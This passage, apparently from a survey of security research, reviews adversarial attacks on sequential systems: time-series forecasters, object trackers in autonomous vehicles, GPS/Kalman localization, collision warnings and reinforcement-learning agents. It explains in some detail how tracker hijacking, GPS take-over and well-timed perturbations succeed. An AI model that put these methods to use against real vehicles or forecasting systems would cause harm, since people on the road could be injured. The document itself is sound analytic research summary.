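An attacker who can make only a few changes also has to decide when to make them. *INTARG*, from April 2026, describes a way to choose those moments when attacking forecasts of electricity use. The attacker has white-box access to the model but sees only a recent stretch of data. Each forecast comes with an interval that should contain the true value. The attacker records the widths of recent intervals and attacks only when the current one is among the widest, for example in the top tenth. Because the threshold moves with the data, the share of moments attacked stays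 roughly constant.

Its main result is a 2.42-fold increase in error when the attacker chooses which moments to attack, compared with an attack without that choice rather than with undisturbed forecasts. The figure counts errors only at the moments attacked. On one dataset of household electricity use, the error was 0.280 when the attacker chose the moments and 0.129 when the attacker did not.

*INTARG* describes the chosen moments as ones where the model is confident, but a wide interval normally means the model is uncertain. The method may therefore be picking moments, such as sudden peaks in demand, when the forecast would have been poor anyway. Its results tables don't give the forecast error at those moments without the attack, so it isn't clear how much of the increase in error the attack caused. Good timing probably helps an attacker, but this experiment doesn't show how much.

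### Preparing one change in advance

A universal perturbation, such as the precomputed noise pattern that fooled the four-frame car detector, requires no prediction. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues built such patterns for image classifiers in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016). Their method goes through a set of sample images one at a time. Whenever the current pattern fails to change an image's label, the method adds the smallest extra change that succeeds, then trims the pattern back to a size limit. It repeats passes through the set until the pattern works on enough of the images.

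Patterns built from 10,000 sample images, and limited so that they were almost invisible, changed the labels of 78% to 94% of new images, depending on the network. A pattern built for one network still changed 39% to 74% of labels when applied to another.

A live attacker can compute a pattern beforehand from old recordings and add it to whatever input arrives. This works because the predictor has the same weak points on many inputs. A linear forecaster is the extreme case, since it applies the same weights to every input and the most damaging pattern is therefore always the same.

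Against a neural network, a pattern that has to work on every input is usually weaker than one fitted closely to a single input. An experiment by Chiquier and colleagues gives a rough idea of the difference. When they played noise generated for one speaker over the speech of another, the word error rate fell from 80.2% to 35.0%. They had not designed that noise to be universal, so a pattern built for that purpose might do better. A pattern can also go out of date. In *Taking Over the Stock Market*, Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2020) used three days of share prices to prepare a pattern that misled trading models for weeks afterwards, but less reliably during a market fall.

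Overlapping windows remain a problem. If the attacker applies a pattern of three changes, a, b and c, to every three-day window, Wednesday needs c in one window, b in the next and a in the one after. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (2018) avoids this conflict in video by repeating the pattern without a break: a, b, c, a, b, c. The attacker does not know which frame the classifier will treat as the start of a clip, but any three frames in a row contain abc, bca or cab. If the pattern works in all three orders, it works on every clip with only one change per frame, though this requirement makes the pattern harder to find.

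### How far recorded results overstate the threat

Four of these studies test the same model against attackers with and without some of the limits. The last column gives the share of the attack's effect that remained under the limits, after subtracting any error or cost present without an attack.

| Study | Limits tested | Measure | With limits | Without limits | Effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
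| Gong and colleagues | Fixed past, unknown future | Success rate | 43.5% | 90.5% | 48% |
| Chiquier and colleagues | Fixed past, unknown future | Word error rate | 80.2% | 100.9% | 77% |
| Miermont and colleagues | Unknown future | Cost to operator | 0.31 | about 0.40 | about 66% |
| *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* | One change per moment | Rise in squared error | 15.5% | 105.3% | 15% |

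In these tests, ignoring the limits overstated an attack's effect by a factor of 1.3 to 7. Results for attacks that edit each window separately, as most attacks on forecasters do, are probably the most overstated, but the factor of 7 comes from one model and one dataset. No study in the table measures the combined effect of all three limits.

Not knowing the future seems to handicap an attacker less than one might expect, because the attacker only has to predict which change is likely to do harm, not the exact next value. But none of the four studies used market prices, which are much harder to predict than speech or daily phone traffic. A market attacker who wants to push a forecast in a chosen direction may cope better with this unpredictability than one who needs to know which way the forecast will be wrong.

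Results from recorded data are more realistic for an attacker who controls the data supply. A dishonest data provider, for example, could rewrite a stored price history before a model reads it, and may already know what happened next.

A low success rate can also be enough for a live attacker, who can try again as new data arrives. If each attempt independently had a 43.5% chance of success, three attempts would give about an 82% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts are less attractive in a market, where each failure can cost money and gives the defender another chance to notice.

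## How a brief corruption persists in a model's memory

A single-snapshot classifier recovers as soon as it receives a clean input, because it keeps nothing from the previous one. A model with an internal state can go on making errors after the attack stops. How long they last depends on which part of the state the attacker changed.

### Errors that fade, stay or grow

For example, a simple smoothing filter might estimate the position of a stationary object. The object is at 0, and the estimate starts there. At each step, the filter moves its estimate a fifth of the way towards the newest reading, a fixed gain of 0.2.

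If an attacker changes one reading to 10, the estimate jumps to 2. Each accurate reading that follows removes a fifth of the remaining error. If the attacker instead makes every reading 1 too high, the filter's error grows gradually towards 1, reaching 0.99 after 20 steps.

If an attacker plants a false velocity in a tracker's state and the tracker then receives no usable readings, the position error grows with every prediction. Each prediction starts from the last one, so a false velocity of 0.5 per step adds 0.5 to the error each time.

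| Step | Error after one false reading of 10 | Error when every reading is 1 too high | Error from a false velocity, with no usable readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 0.36 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.28 | 0.49 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.02 | 0.59 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 2.5 |

Memory doesn't increase the total error caused by the single false reading, even though this is the most obvious case of persistence. The errors in that column would add up to 10 if they continued indefinitely. A model with no memory would have the same total, because it would be wrong by 10 once and then recover. Smoothing spreads the error over time and cuts its peak from 10 to 2, which helps the defender if only large errors are dangerous.

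A steady bias suits the attacker better than a single large error. Ten readings that are each 1 too high distort the data by the same total amount as one reading that is 10 too high. But after the tenth step they leave an error of 0.89, while a single false reading at the first step would leave only 0.27. They are also less likely to fail an outlier test, because no reading is more than 1 away from the prediction.

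A false velocity can do the most damage, but only if accurate readings don't correct it, so the attacker needs the tracker to stop using those readings.

### Tracker hijacking

Besides linking detections across frames, a tracker needs rules for when to start and end a track, which is its running record of one object. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual rules for a camera that takes 30 frames a second. The tracker creates a track only after the detector has found an object in 6 frames (0.2 seconds), which filters out momentary false detections. It deletes a track only after 60 frames (two seconds) without a matching detection, so it does not lose a car whenever the detector briefly misses it.

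The deletion rule is a good defence against an attack that only hides an object. If a printed patch on the back of a car makes the detector miss the car, the tracker keeps predicting its position for two seconds, so the patch has to work in about 60 consecutive frames to erase the car from the tracker. Jia and colleagues put the required success rate at over 98% of frames, which no existing attack had reached. Even that may be too low, because if each frame independently had a 98.3% chance of success, the chance of 60 successes in a row would be only about 36%.

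Jia and colleagues, who worked at Baidu and the University of California, Irvine, found a way to use the tracker's memory instead of waiting for it to expire:

1. The tracker predicts where the car will be in the next frame.
2. The attack suppresses the detector's true box around the car and produces a similar box slightly to one side.
3. The false box still overlaps the predicted position, so the tracker assigns it to the car's existing track. The filter treats the shift as movement and gives the track a sideways velocity.
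4. When the attack stops, the detector finds the car in its true position again. By then the track may have moved too far away for the two to match.

The track then continues on its false course for up to 60 frames, while the tracker takes 6 frames to start a new track for the real car. At 30 frames a second, a box that shifts sideways by half a metre in one frame implies a speed of 15 metres a second. A filter that adopted only a tenth of that speed would make the track drift 3 metres in two seconds, nearly the width of a traffic lane.

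This could make a parked car seem to pull out in front of an autonomous vehicle, which might then brake sharply. It could also make a car ahead seem to move out of the way. Under the memory rules, the false obstacle can last two seconds, but the real car ahead is missing for only 0.2 seconds, in which a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h covers less than 3 metres.

Jia and colleagues tested the attack on 20 video clips, half for each scenario. With three attacked frames, it succeeded nearly 100% of the time, while an attack that tried only to hide the car succeeded at most 25% of the time. The hiding attack sometimes succeeded because the autonomous vehicle turned while the other car was hidden, leaving the old track in the wrong place. One attacked frame hijacked the track in 30% or 50% of cases, depending on how the researchers tuned the filter.

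An attack counted as successful if the real car no longer matched any existing track when the attack stopped; no crash was required. The researchers edited recorded video rather than printing patches. The near-100% figure assumes that the attack has already fooled the detector in three frames in a row, so it measures how easily the tracker's memory fails once it receives false boxes, not how easily an attacker can produce them.

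### Later tests of hijacking

Producing the false boxes was the difficult part. In *ControlLoc*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated the 2019 attack using the tracker from Baidu's Apollo driving software. The attack succeeded in only 24.8% of attempts on three detectors and 8.3% on a fourth. It often hid the car without creating a replacement box, left the true box unchanged or produced several boxes at once.

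Ma and colleagues improved the method by replacing the true box before adjusting the position of the false one. Across sixteen combinations of four detectors and four trackers, the new attack succeeded 98.1% of the time and needed 2.8 frames on average. The attackers had full knowledge of the detector but not of the tracker. The tracker's memory was therefore as vulnerable as the 2019 study had suggested, and the retest's poor results came mainly from the attack on the detector.

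The researchers also put printed patches on a real car and filmed it inside a parking structure and on the structure's roof. The attack worked in 77.5% of 40 clips. On the *ControlLoc* project page, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) report a success rate of about 0% for the older method in physical tests. Ma and colleagues presented the improved attack at a leading security conference in October 2025.

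Ma and colleagues tested how a hijacked track would affect a vehicle by feeding tracks modelled on the physical tests into Apollo in a driving simulator. Across 160 runs at 20 or 40 km/h, false obstacles caused unnecessary emergency stops about 91% of the time, and tracks that moved out of the way led to collisions about 71% of the time. Missing obstacles were therefore more dangerous than one would expect from the 0.2-second gap. These runs were only simulated, though, and the researchers supplied the false tracks directly rather than having the simulator produce them from its own camera images.

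Besides hijacking a track, an attacker can corrupt it by identity switching, which changes the label the tracker assigns to an object. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (2025) distinguishes the two and classes the 2019 attack by Jia and colleagues as offline. They computed the altered frames from recorded clips, so their results don't show that an attacker could adapt the patch as a scene unfolded. A patch prepared beforehand, like the ones in the parking structure, avoids this problem.

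An attacker who can corrupt every frame doesn't need the effect to persist. In *Adversarial Tracking* (2026), Wu, Chan and colleagues tested whether ordinary tracking methods, including the Kalman filter, would dampen such an attack. They altered 300 consecutive frames on each of seven simulated maps so that the detector reported many objects that did not exist. They measured the effect partly by HOTA, a score out of 100 that combines how accurately a tracker finds objects with how consistently it keeps their identities. Four trackers using the YOLOv3 detector scored 53 to 56 without the attack and 15 to 17 under it. The attack was weaker with YOLOv4, but scores still fell to between 25 and 27.

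The tracker helped in the early frames, when the attack had produced few false objects, and tracking was largely unaffected. It gave little protection once the false detections became frequent and steady, because its rules count an object as real if it keeps appearing. In a related test that used one precomputed pattern for all frames, the false objects were mostly classified as birds or chairs, which a system that tracks only vehicles would often filter out.

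### Trackers with a learned memory

The trackers in these tests store each object's position, velocity and sometimes a description of its appearance, and match detections to tracks by fixed rules. Some newer trackers replace most of this with a neural network. For each object, the network stores a list of numbers, called a track query, that describes the object's movement and appearance. It updates the list with every frame and uses it to find the object in the next one.

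*Out of Sight, Out of Track* (Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces two white-box attacks on such memories. One creates convincing false tracks that take up places in a fixed-size memory and push out real objects. The other alters an image so that the network's new description of each object no longer resembles its old one, which breaks the link between them.

In one video of pedestrians, the researchers altered only frame 10. By frame 11, a tracker called MeMOTR had lost every track. It had recovered none by frame 20, although the later images were clean, and it did not begin to create new tracks until frame 25, 15 frames after the attack.

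That is one selected example. Averages over whole sets of videos give a more mixed picture:

| Attack on MeMOTR | HOTA, moderately busy scenes | HOTA, dense crowds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4 | 69.6 |
| Simple flood of false detections | 42.4 | 62.5 |
| Tracker hijacking (adapted from Jia and colleagues) | 55.9 | 57.2 |
| Memory corruption | 41.6 | 37.7 |

In dense crowds, MeMOTR withstood a simple flood of false detections but not an attack that corrupted its memory. Bouzidi and colleagues take this as evidence that such trackers filter out brief noise and are vulnerable mainly to attacks designed for their memory. But in the less crowded scenes, the simple flood did almost as much damage as the memory attack, so a specialised attack is not always necessary.

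The table also shows that learned memory does not make a tracker immune to the older hijacking method, which lowered MeMOTR's score by 11 or 12 points. Another tracker, MOTRv2, lost only about one point to hijacking in dense crowds. Bouzidi and colleagues argue that older trackers contain errors better because they match detections anew in each frame. The hijacking results make this doubtful, because that matching relies on a velocity carried over from earlier frames.

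These attacks would be hard to carry out live. Computing the change for one frame took about three seconds, roughly 90 times the interval between frames at 30 frames a second. The researchers also simulated the blur and coloured stripes that interference with a camera might cause. In dense crowds, these lowered the scores of four of the five trackers by only 5 to 8 points, but the fifth lost up to 19. All the videos showed pedestrians, and the researchers did not connect the trackers to a vehicle.

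### How a false GPS signal can take over

A driving system usually compares several sources to work out its position. Shen and colleagues studied whether this protects it against GPS spoofing, in which an attacker transmits false satellite signals. They chose Apollo's localization software, which combines GPS with motion sensors and a lidar system that matches laser scans to a detailed map. GPS supplies one position a second and lidar supplies five.

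The researchers searched for the most damaging false GPS readings in each ten-second stretch of a four-minute drive. Even these readings moved the estimated position by less than 50 centimetres in 71% of the stretches. A shift of about 90 centimetres would be needed to send the car off a local road, and about 2.4 metres to send it into the opposite lane.

The outlier test limited the effect of the first false GPS reading to at most 6 centimetres. Five lidar readings then pulled the estimate back towards the true position before the next false GPS reading arrived. In a simulated drive without sensor noise, no attack could move the estimate by more than 7.6 centimetres.

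The strongest attacks moved the estimate by more than 2 metres in 14% of the stretches. In those stretches the error grew exponentially, which Shen and colleagues call the take-over effect.

The corruption begins when the filter is unsure of the car's position, because a less certain prediction gives each GPS reading a higher gain. If the GPS variance is 1, raising the predicted variance from 0.1 to 1 raises the gain from 0.09 to 0.5, so a false reading moves the estimate more than five times as far. If the lidar system also reports high uncertainty, its readings have less weight and undo less of the error.

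Once the estimate has moved far enough, the outlier test can reject true readings and accept false ones. Suppose the false signal has pulled the estimate 3 metres to the left, and the prediction and both sensors each have a variance of 1. A true lidar reading differs from the prediction by 3 metres, which gives a test value of 3² ÷ (1 + 1) = 4.5. This exceeds the usual threshold of 3.841, so the filter rejects the reading. A false GPS reading another metre to the left gives 1² ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5 and passes. With the lidar readings excluded, the attacker can move the estimate further away in small steps.

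Tracker hijacking works in a similar way. In both cases, the false inputs change the prediction that the system checks later inputs against, so it stops using the accurate ones and the error doesn't fade as it did in the smoothing filter.

To support their explanation, Shen and colleagues changed the uncertainty in the noise-free drive and found that more uncertainty generally allowed larger errors. In the real drive, they also found that take-over was more common when the filter or the lidar system was uncertain, although the correlations were moderate (0.42 and 0.44).

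### How often the attack succeeded

An attacker outside the car cannot see how uncertain the filter is, but can observe how the car responds. Shen and colleagues' attack first applies a small, constant offset to the GPS position. If the car drifts noticeably from the middle of its lane, the filter is probably in an uncertain period, and the attacker starts increasing the offset. The car moves in the opposite direction to the offset because the control system corrects for a deviation that does not exist.

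The researchers tested the attack on six recordings of real drives, one from Apollo and five from KAIST, a Korean university. They counted the share of starting moments from which the attack succeeded within two minutes:

| Choice of attack settings | Off the road | Into the opposite lane |
|---|---|---|
| Best settings for each recording | at least 97% | at least 91.3% |
| Settings chosen beforehand from other recordings | 84.2% on average | 80.7% on average |

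The lower figures are more realistic, because an attacker could not know the best settings for a drive that had not yet happened.

These rates are consistent with the finding that fusion usually resists spoofing, because the attacker can wait for a vulnerable moment. In the Apollo recording, the strongest attack could push the estimate far enough to leave a local road in 24% of ten-second stretches. If the twelve stretches in two minutes were independent, the chance that at least one was vulnerable would be about 96%. Uncertain periods probably cluster, so this is only a rough guide. An attacker who increased the offset immediately, without waiting for the car to drift, succeeded from only about 10% of starting moments in the same recording.

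The success rates also depend on several assumptions:

- The attacker can follow the car for two minutes and control the position its GPS receiver reports.
- The attacker can measure the car's true position accurately. When the researchers tripled the expected spoofing errors, success in the Apollo recording fell from 98% to 84% for leaving the road and from 97% to 74% for entering the opposite lane.
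- The car always steers towards the middle of its lane and has no separate check that would stop it.

The KAIST recordings had no suitable map for the lidar system, so the researchers gave it the true positions instead. This probably made the attack harder, since uncertainty in the lidar system is one of the conditions for take-over. They also ran the complete Apollo system in a simulator, where the attack drove the car into a road barrier and a traffic sign. They did not test the attack on a real vehicle.

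The researchers had access to only one commercial-grade localization program, Apollo's. They also tried the attack on two public filters and succeeded every time, but those filters were so unstable that even random GPS errors usually forced the car off the road. The results are therefore weak evidence about other companies' vehicles.

### Whether the weakness remains

Researchers still treated the problem as unsolved in 2025 and 2026. *SoK*, a 2026 survey of vehicle security, describes localization as often relying on Kalman-type filters and as vulnerable to spoofing. *The Ghost Navigator* (2025) argues that earlier studies overlooked how a vehicle's own movement affects an attack's success. Jung and Yoon's *Neutralization of IMU-Based GPS Spoofing Detection using external IMU sensor* (2025) reports experiments with a related filter in which false positions could still get past a check based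 on motion sensors.

Defences fall into three groups, according to *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026): integrity checks inside the receiver, analysis of the radio signal, and comparisons between sensors. Several antennas can reveal a false signal by its direction, but many vehicles lack the hardware. Comparing sensors needs less equipment, although a careful attacker can evade detection with a false route that fits both the car's actual movements and the road network.

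The take-over mechanism is therefore still relevant, but Shen and colleagues' percentages come from one product as it was in 2020. A different filter, a lidar system with less uncertainty or an independent check on the car's lane could change them considerably.

### Stale memory without an attacker

Memory can mislead a driving model even when every input is genuine. A plan to turn left may be useful for the next few frames, but it becomes harmful if the navigation command then changes to going straight. *MomADv2* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a model that plans a car's path from camera images and can reuse its recent plans.

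They compared several ways of using the memory on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. The collision rate is the share of planned paths that would have run into another road user, averaged over horizons of one to six seconds:

| Use of earlier plans | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 0.92% |
| Earlier plans combined without filtering | 1.01% |
| Only plans made under the same driving command | 0.89% |
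| The same, but only from an unbroken sequence of frames | 0.83% |
| Full selective memory | 0.76% |

Compared with no memory, unfiltered memory led to about nine more collisions per 10,000 cases, while careful selection led to 16 fewer. These differences are small, and other road users could not react to the planned path because the drives were recorded. Still, each additional filter improved the result, which suggests that the problem was the choice of memories rather than memory itself.

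Keeping more of the past also helped only up to a point. On NAVSIM, another driving benchmark, the model scored 88.2 out of 100 with one earlier plan, 89.9 with four and 87.7 with eight. Limiting how long old information can influence a decision can therefore improve performance on clean data, and the same limit would shorten the effect of a brief attack.

MomADv2 has other safeguards that could slow the spread of an error. It stores each plan as it was before memory influenced it, so a correction based on a bad memory does not become part of the next memory. It also clears the memory when the sequence of frames breaks, and uses the current frame alone if no earlier plan is suitable. But its filters test whether an old plan fits the present command and the model's present plan, so a corruption that shifted both plans in the same direction could pass, just as a steady GPS bias can pass an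 outlier test.

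## Attacks planned over many steps

An attacker who must commit to each change before seeing the next input can still plan ahead. A planned attack chooses each change for its effect on both the current step and later ones, while a greedy attack chooses whichever change helps most at the current step. If greedy attacks worked just as well, planning would add little to the danger for sequential predictors.

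### Steering a forecast at the least cost

In the attack that Chen and Zhu describe, the environment is a single quantity that changes over time, and a linear forecaster predicts it from its latest values. At each step, the attacker sees the current value and adds a push, u, to the next one. The push changes the quantity itself rather than a record of it, so it also affects later values.

The attacker has a target for each forecast and tries to minimize the average of this cost:

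cost = Σ β × (forecast − target)² + λ × Σ u²

The first part grows as forecasts get further from the attacker's targets, and the second grows with the attacker's effort, weighted by λ. Each forecast has a weight β, between 0 and 1, for how much the attacker cares about it. An attacker might care about every forecast for the next day, or only about forecasts for one final date.

If the environment follows a linear rule, a method called the linear-quadratic regulator finds the best attack exactly. It works backwards from the last step, because the attacker's change there has no later consequences.

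Suppose a quantity stays at 10 unless someone pushes it, and a forecaster always predicts that the next value will equal the current one. An attacker wants two successive forecasts to be close to 0 and can make one push before each, with β and λ both equal to 1. If the attacker does nothing, the total loss is 10² + 10² = 200.

1. The regulator starts with the second push. If the first push has left the quantity at x, the second costs u² and leaves a miss of (x + u)². The best choice is u = −x/2, and the two costs then add up to x²/2.
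2. It then turns to the first push, which moves the quantity to x = 10 + u. This costs u² for the effort, x² for the first miss and x²/2 for everything that follows. The total is smallest at u = −6.
3. The attacker now carries out the plan. A push of −6 moves the quantity to 4, and a push of −2 moves it to 2. The cost is 36 + 16 + 4 + 4 = 60.

A greedy attacker would push by −5 and then −2.5, at a cost of 62.5. The planned attack pushes harder at first because the first push affects both forecasts.

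The calculation is the same with more steps. At each stage, one quadratic expression sums up all the later penalties, so the regulator doesn't need to compare whole sequences of pushes. For each step, it produces a rule that gives the best push for whatever values the attacker sees, so the attacker can respond to random changes.

### When greed backfires

The greedy attack does only slightly worse in that example, but Chen and Zhu also tested one where it was disastrous. Each new value in their simulation was 0.4 times the latest value, minus 0.3 times the one before, minus 0.7 times the one before that, plus a little noise. Starting from 10, the values swung back and forth around zero. The forecaster used nearly the same weights: 0.41, −0.29 and −0.68. The attacker wanted the next-step forecasts to swing only half as widely.

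Over 50 trials of 15 steps each, the attacker's mean cost was 133.9 with no attack, 11.5 with the planned attack and 1,492 with the greedy one, so the greedy attack was far worse for the attacker than not attacking.

This happens because of the weights the predictor gives to past values. To lower one forecast by 1, a greedy attacker who ignores effort has to lower the latest value by 1 ÷ 0.41, or about 2.4. Two steps later, that change has a weight of −0.68 and raises a forecast by about 1.7. Cancelling this rise takes a larger change, which causes a larger error later. To keep every forecast on target, the attacker would have to hold the quantity 2.4, then 1.7, 5.3, 6.6 and 13.4 below its undisturbed path. Chen and Zhu's greedy attacker counts effort, so it corrects only part of each miss, but with these weights the deviations still eventually grow by about a fifth at every step. The planned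 attack accounts for these later effects from the start.

Planning helped much less in a test on US gross national product (GNP), which used a non-linear model of quarterly growth from 1947 to 1991. The attacker wanted every forecast of growth in the final quarter to be close to 1%. In units of 0.0001, the mean cost was 6.87 with no attack, 3.23 with the greedy attack and 3.03 with the planned one, which is only 6% lower than the greedy attack. The greedy attack probably did nearly as well because this forecaster's weights, 0.33 and 0.13, are both positive, so a change that raises one forecast tends to raise the next one too.

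The mathematics also does not establish whether anyone could make the pushes. In the GNP run that Chen and Zhu show in detail, a single push by the planned attack added 5.9 percentage points to one quarter's growth.

### Delaying a collision warning by half a second

Forward collision warning alerts drivers who are about to hit the vehicle ahead. In *Sequential Attacks on Kalman Filter-based Forward Collision Warning Systems*, Ma, Sharp and colleagues (2020) attacked a version that uses a Kalman filter to combine camera and radar measurements of that vehicle's distance and speed. The system shows a green light if the gap is steady or growing, yellow if it is shrinking but still safe, and red if it is shrinking and too short.

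The attacker wanted either to suppress the red light before a real collision or to produce one when there was no danger, so that the driver would brake and the car behind would hit her. The attacker knew the filter's settings and could alter the camera's measurements but not the radar's. To avoid notice, the attacker tried to leave the lights unchanged until the chosen moment.

Since the attacker could not know future measurements, the attack made a new plan for every camera frame, 20 times a second:

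1. It worked out what the filter would estimate if there were no attack.
2. From that estimate, it predicted the coming measurements as if there were no noise.
3. It computed the smallest series of changes that would produce the desired lights.
4. It applied only the first change, discarded the rest and started again at the next frame.

Engineers call this model predictive control. Each new measurement corrects the plan, so errors in the predictions have less time to build up.

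Ma and colleagues also modelled the driver, who brakes once a red light has been on for 1.2 seconds and releases the brake 1.2 seconds after the light turns off. They recorded camera and radar data in a driving simulator, then used the driver model to calculate whether the cars would collide.

In the first scenario, the car was closing on the vehicle ahead at 10 metres a second. Without an attack, the driver would start braking 14.57 metres away and need 12.76 metres to avoid a crash. The attack kept the light green for ten frames, or half a second, so the driver started braking 9.58 metres away, which was too late.

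In the second scenario, the vehicle ahead was pulling away and another car was following 7 metres behind. The attack turned the light red in 39 of the 40 targeted frames. The driver would brake for almost two seconds, long enough for the car behind to hit her if its driver did not react.

Preparation time made some difference. When the attacker could not alter anything before the target frames, the attack on the second scenario missed the first three frames and caused no collision, although by the same arithmetic the cars ended up only about 30 centimetres apart. With 1.25 seconds of preparation, it missed only one frame. In the first scenario, the attack without preparation missed one of the ten frames. That would probably not have saved the driver, who responds only to a red light that lasts 1.2 seconds.

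In a comparison by Ma and colleagues, their planned attack was less conspicuous but no more powerful than a greedy attack that always altered the measurements as much as possible. Given 1.25 seconds of preparation, the greedy attack produced every desired light in both scenarios, doing slightly better than the planned attack. However, it also changed nearly all the lights before the target frames. In the second scenario, it turned them red too early, whereas the planned attack turned some of them yellow. In the first, the greedy attack's total effort, measured by the squared changes to the measurements, was about 30 times that of the planned attack.

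Even the planned attack required large changes to the measurements. When the researchers limited each change to 14 metres for distance or 14 metres a second for speed, the attacker could not turn any of the ten target frames green in the first scenario. A limit of 16 allowed four frames, and only a limit of 18 allowed all ten. With a change of 18 metres a second, the camera data show a vehicle moving away at 8 metres a second while the radar data show it approaching at 10. The simulated system did not compare the two sensors in this way.

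### Striking only at critical steps

Some attackers plan when to act as well as how. Researchers have studied such attacks mainly on reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The attacker alters the agent's observations so that it picks a bad action.

In the video game Pong, a wrong move matters much more when the ball is about to reach the paddle than when it is far away. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used the agent's preferences to identify the moments that matter. Their method subtracts the probability of the agent's least preferred action from that of its most preferred one. If the agent would move up with probability 0.9 and down with probability 0.02, the difference is 0.88, which suggests the choice is important. The attack strikes when the difference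 exceeds a threshold and tries to make the agent take its least preferred action. In five Atari games, striking at about 25% of steps reduced the agents' scores as much as striking at every step.

This rule does not look ahead, and an agent can strongly prefer one action even when the choice matters little. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that the rule attacked a simulated racing car mainly on straight stretches, where the car earned the most reward by driving fast. At each step, their own method tests 200 false steering angles, uses a learned model to predict where each would put the car three steps later, and attacks only if one of them would take the car far enough from the middle of the road. It tends to attack near corners, where the car is less stable. Altering one step was usually enough to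 make the car crash or lose control, while the preference rule needed to alter about 80 steps out of 400 for the same effect.

In *Sharpening the Spear*, Fan, Lei and Chang (2025) trained an attacker to time its own attacks on simulated cars turning left across traffic or merging onto a main road. The attacker first learned from recordings of successful attacks, then trained against the car. It could alter at most 4 steps in a drive of up to 30 steps.

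| Study | Agent | Steps attacked | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Five Atari games | About 25% | Same loss of score as attacking every step |
| Sun and colleagues | Pong and Breakout | 2 steps | Agent misses the ball |
| Sun and colleagues | Racing car | 1 step in about 400 | Usually a crash or loss of control |
| Fan and colleagues | Left turn and merging | At most 4 in 30 | Collisions in 56% to 83% of drives, up from 0% to 2% |

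An earlier version of the driving attack, in *Less is More* (2024), caused collisions in over 90% of drives in most tests. Both sets of results come from simulators. The driving agents that Fan and colleagues attacked had trained for only 14,000 steps, so agents trained for longer might be harder to mislead.

These results show that a well-timed attack can succeed with far fewer changes. They also suggest that tests that attack at fixed intervals, such as one in the *ARB4WM* benchmark, may understate the danger. Sun and colleagues report that an earlier attack of this kind had to alter about 120 steps in each episode.

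However, the part of the premise about timing is true of any system that acts repeatedly, whether or not it has a memory. The agents in Fan and colleagues' study chose each action from the current speeds and positions of nearby cars, and kept no record of earlier ones. They were still vulnerable to well-timed attacks because their actions had consequences and some moments were more dangerous than others. A car that relied on a single-snapshot classifier to read traffic lights would have the same problem, since an error at a busy junction matters more than one on an empty road.

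A predictor's memory can even dilute a brief attack, as the smoothing filter did. *CIVA* (2026), which attacks agents that learn an internal simulation of their surroundings, lists this "recurrent dilution" among its main obstacles.

### How much planning adds

*Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner comparison of planned and greedy jamming, because both simulated attackers had the same information. Each blocks the commands sent to a machine, which then keeps repeating the last command it received. The greedy attacker predicts one step ahead and jams whenever the machine would become less stable. The other learns by trial and error when jamming will benefit it later.

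Against a standard controller for a simulated drone, the greedy attacker caused a crash in 58% of runs, and its successful attacks needed an average of 2.07 seconds of jamming. The learned attacker caused a crash in every run and needed an average of 0.76 seconds. The drone can fail by tilting too far or by drifting too far sideways or vertically, and Haroon and colleagues think that having several ways to cause a crash gave the learned attacker more to exploit.

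Planning helped less on a simple pendulum, which can fail only by falling over. Both attackers needed about the same jamming time, although the greedy one failed in 13% of runs against one controller. On two of the drone's other controllers, a fixed schedule of bursts that ignored the drone's state needed about half as much jamming as the learned attacker, because the bursts happened to match the controller's rhythm.

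Haroon and colleagues also proved that there is a minimum number of steps that no plan can avoid. They measured instability by a quantity V, which has to rise from a starting value V₀ to a critical value before a crash can occur. If one blocked step can multiply V by at most G², the attacker needs at least

log(V at the crash point ÷ V₀) ÷ (2 × log G)

blocked steps. For the drone, G was 1.26 and the first logarithm was 2.21, which gives a minimum of 5 steps, or 0.2 seconds. The proof applies to a linear approximation of the drone. In the full simulation, the learned attacker needed about 19 steps on average. A controller that receives a genuine command often enough can thus prevent some attacks however well the attacker plans.

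Once an attack takes future rewards into account, coordinating its changes more closely seems to add little. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that makes each change depend on the ones before it. The method performed only about 3% better than earlier attacks that already took future rewards into account.

### Planning without knowing the system

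To plan an attack, an attacker must be able to predict what each change will do, and a real attacker may not be able to. Most of these studies gave the attacker a lot of help. In Ma and colleagues' study, the attacker knew the filter's settings, and in Fan and colleagues' study, it computed its changes from the driving agent's network.

Chen and Zhu tested an attacker who knew neither the environment nor the forecaster but could see both the values and the forecasts. After watching for 17 steps, the attacker fitted simple linear models to both, made a plan, and updated the models and the plan at every later step. Over 100 trials, the mean cost was 4.20, compared with 1.43 for an attacker who knew both systems. In the run they show, the forecasts behaved erratically for about five steps and then settled near the target. Not knowing the systems therefore made the attack less effective but did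 not prevent it, at least for an environment with one quantity and a simple rule. The erratic period could also reveal the attack.

Attacks of this kind are harder to carry out in less predictable surroundings. Lin and colleagues also tried to lure game-playing agents into chosen situations by predicting future video frames and planning a series of false moves. For situations up to 40 steps ahead, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It worked less well in the other two, where several enemies moved at random and the predictions were less accurate.

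An attacker can learn from practice instead of using an explicit model, but nobody could practise with a real car in traffic on the scale used in these two studies. Sun and colleagues' prediction models needed about 20 million frames of training data. Their attacker that used no prediction model and no special knowledge of the task succeeded by altering five or fewer steps, but it needed 8 million frames of practice in the robot simulations. Fan and colleagues' attacker practised for 512,000 steps.

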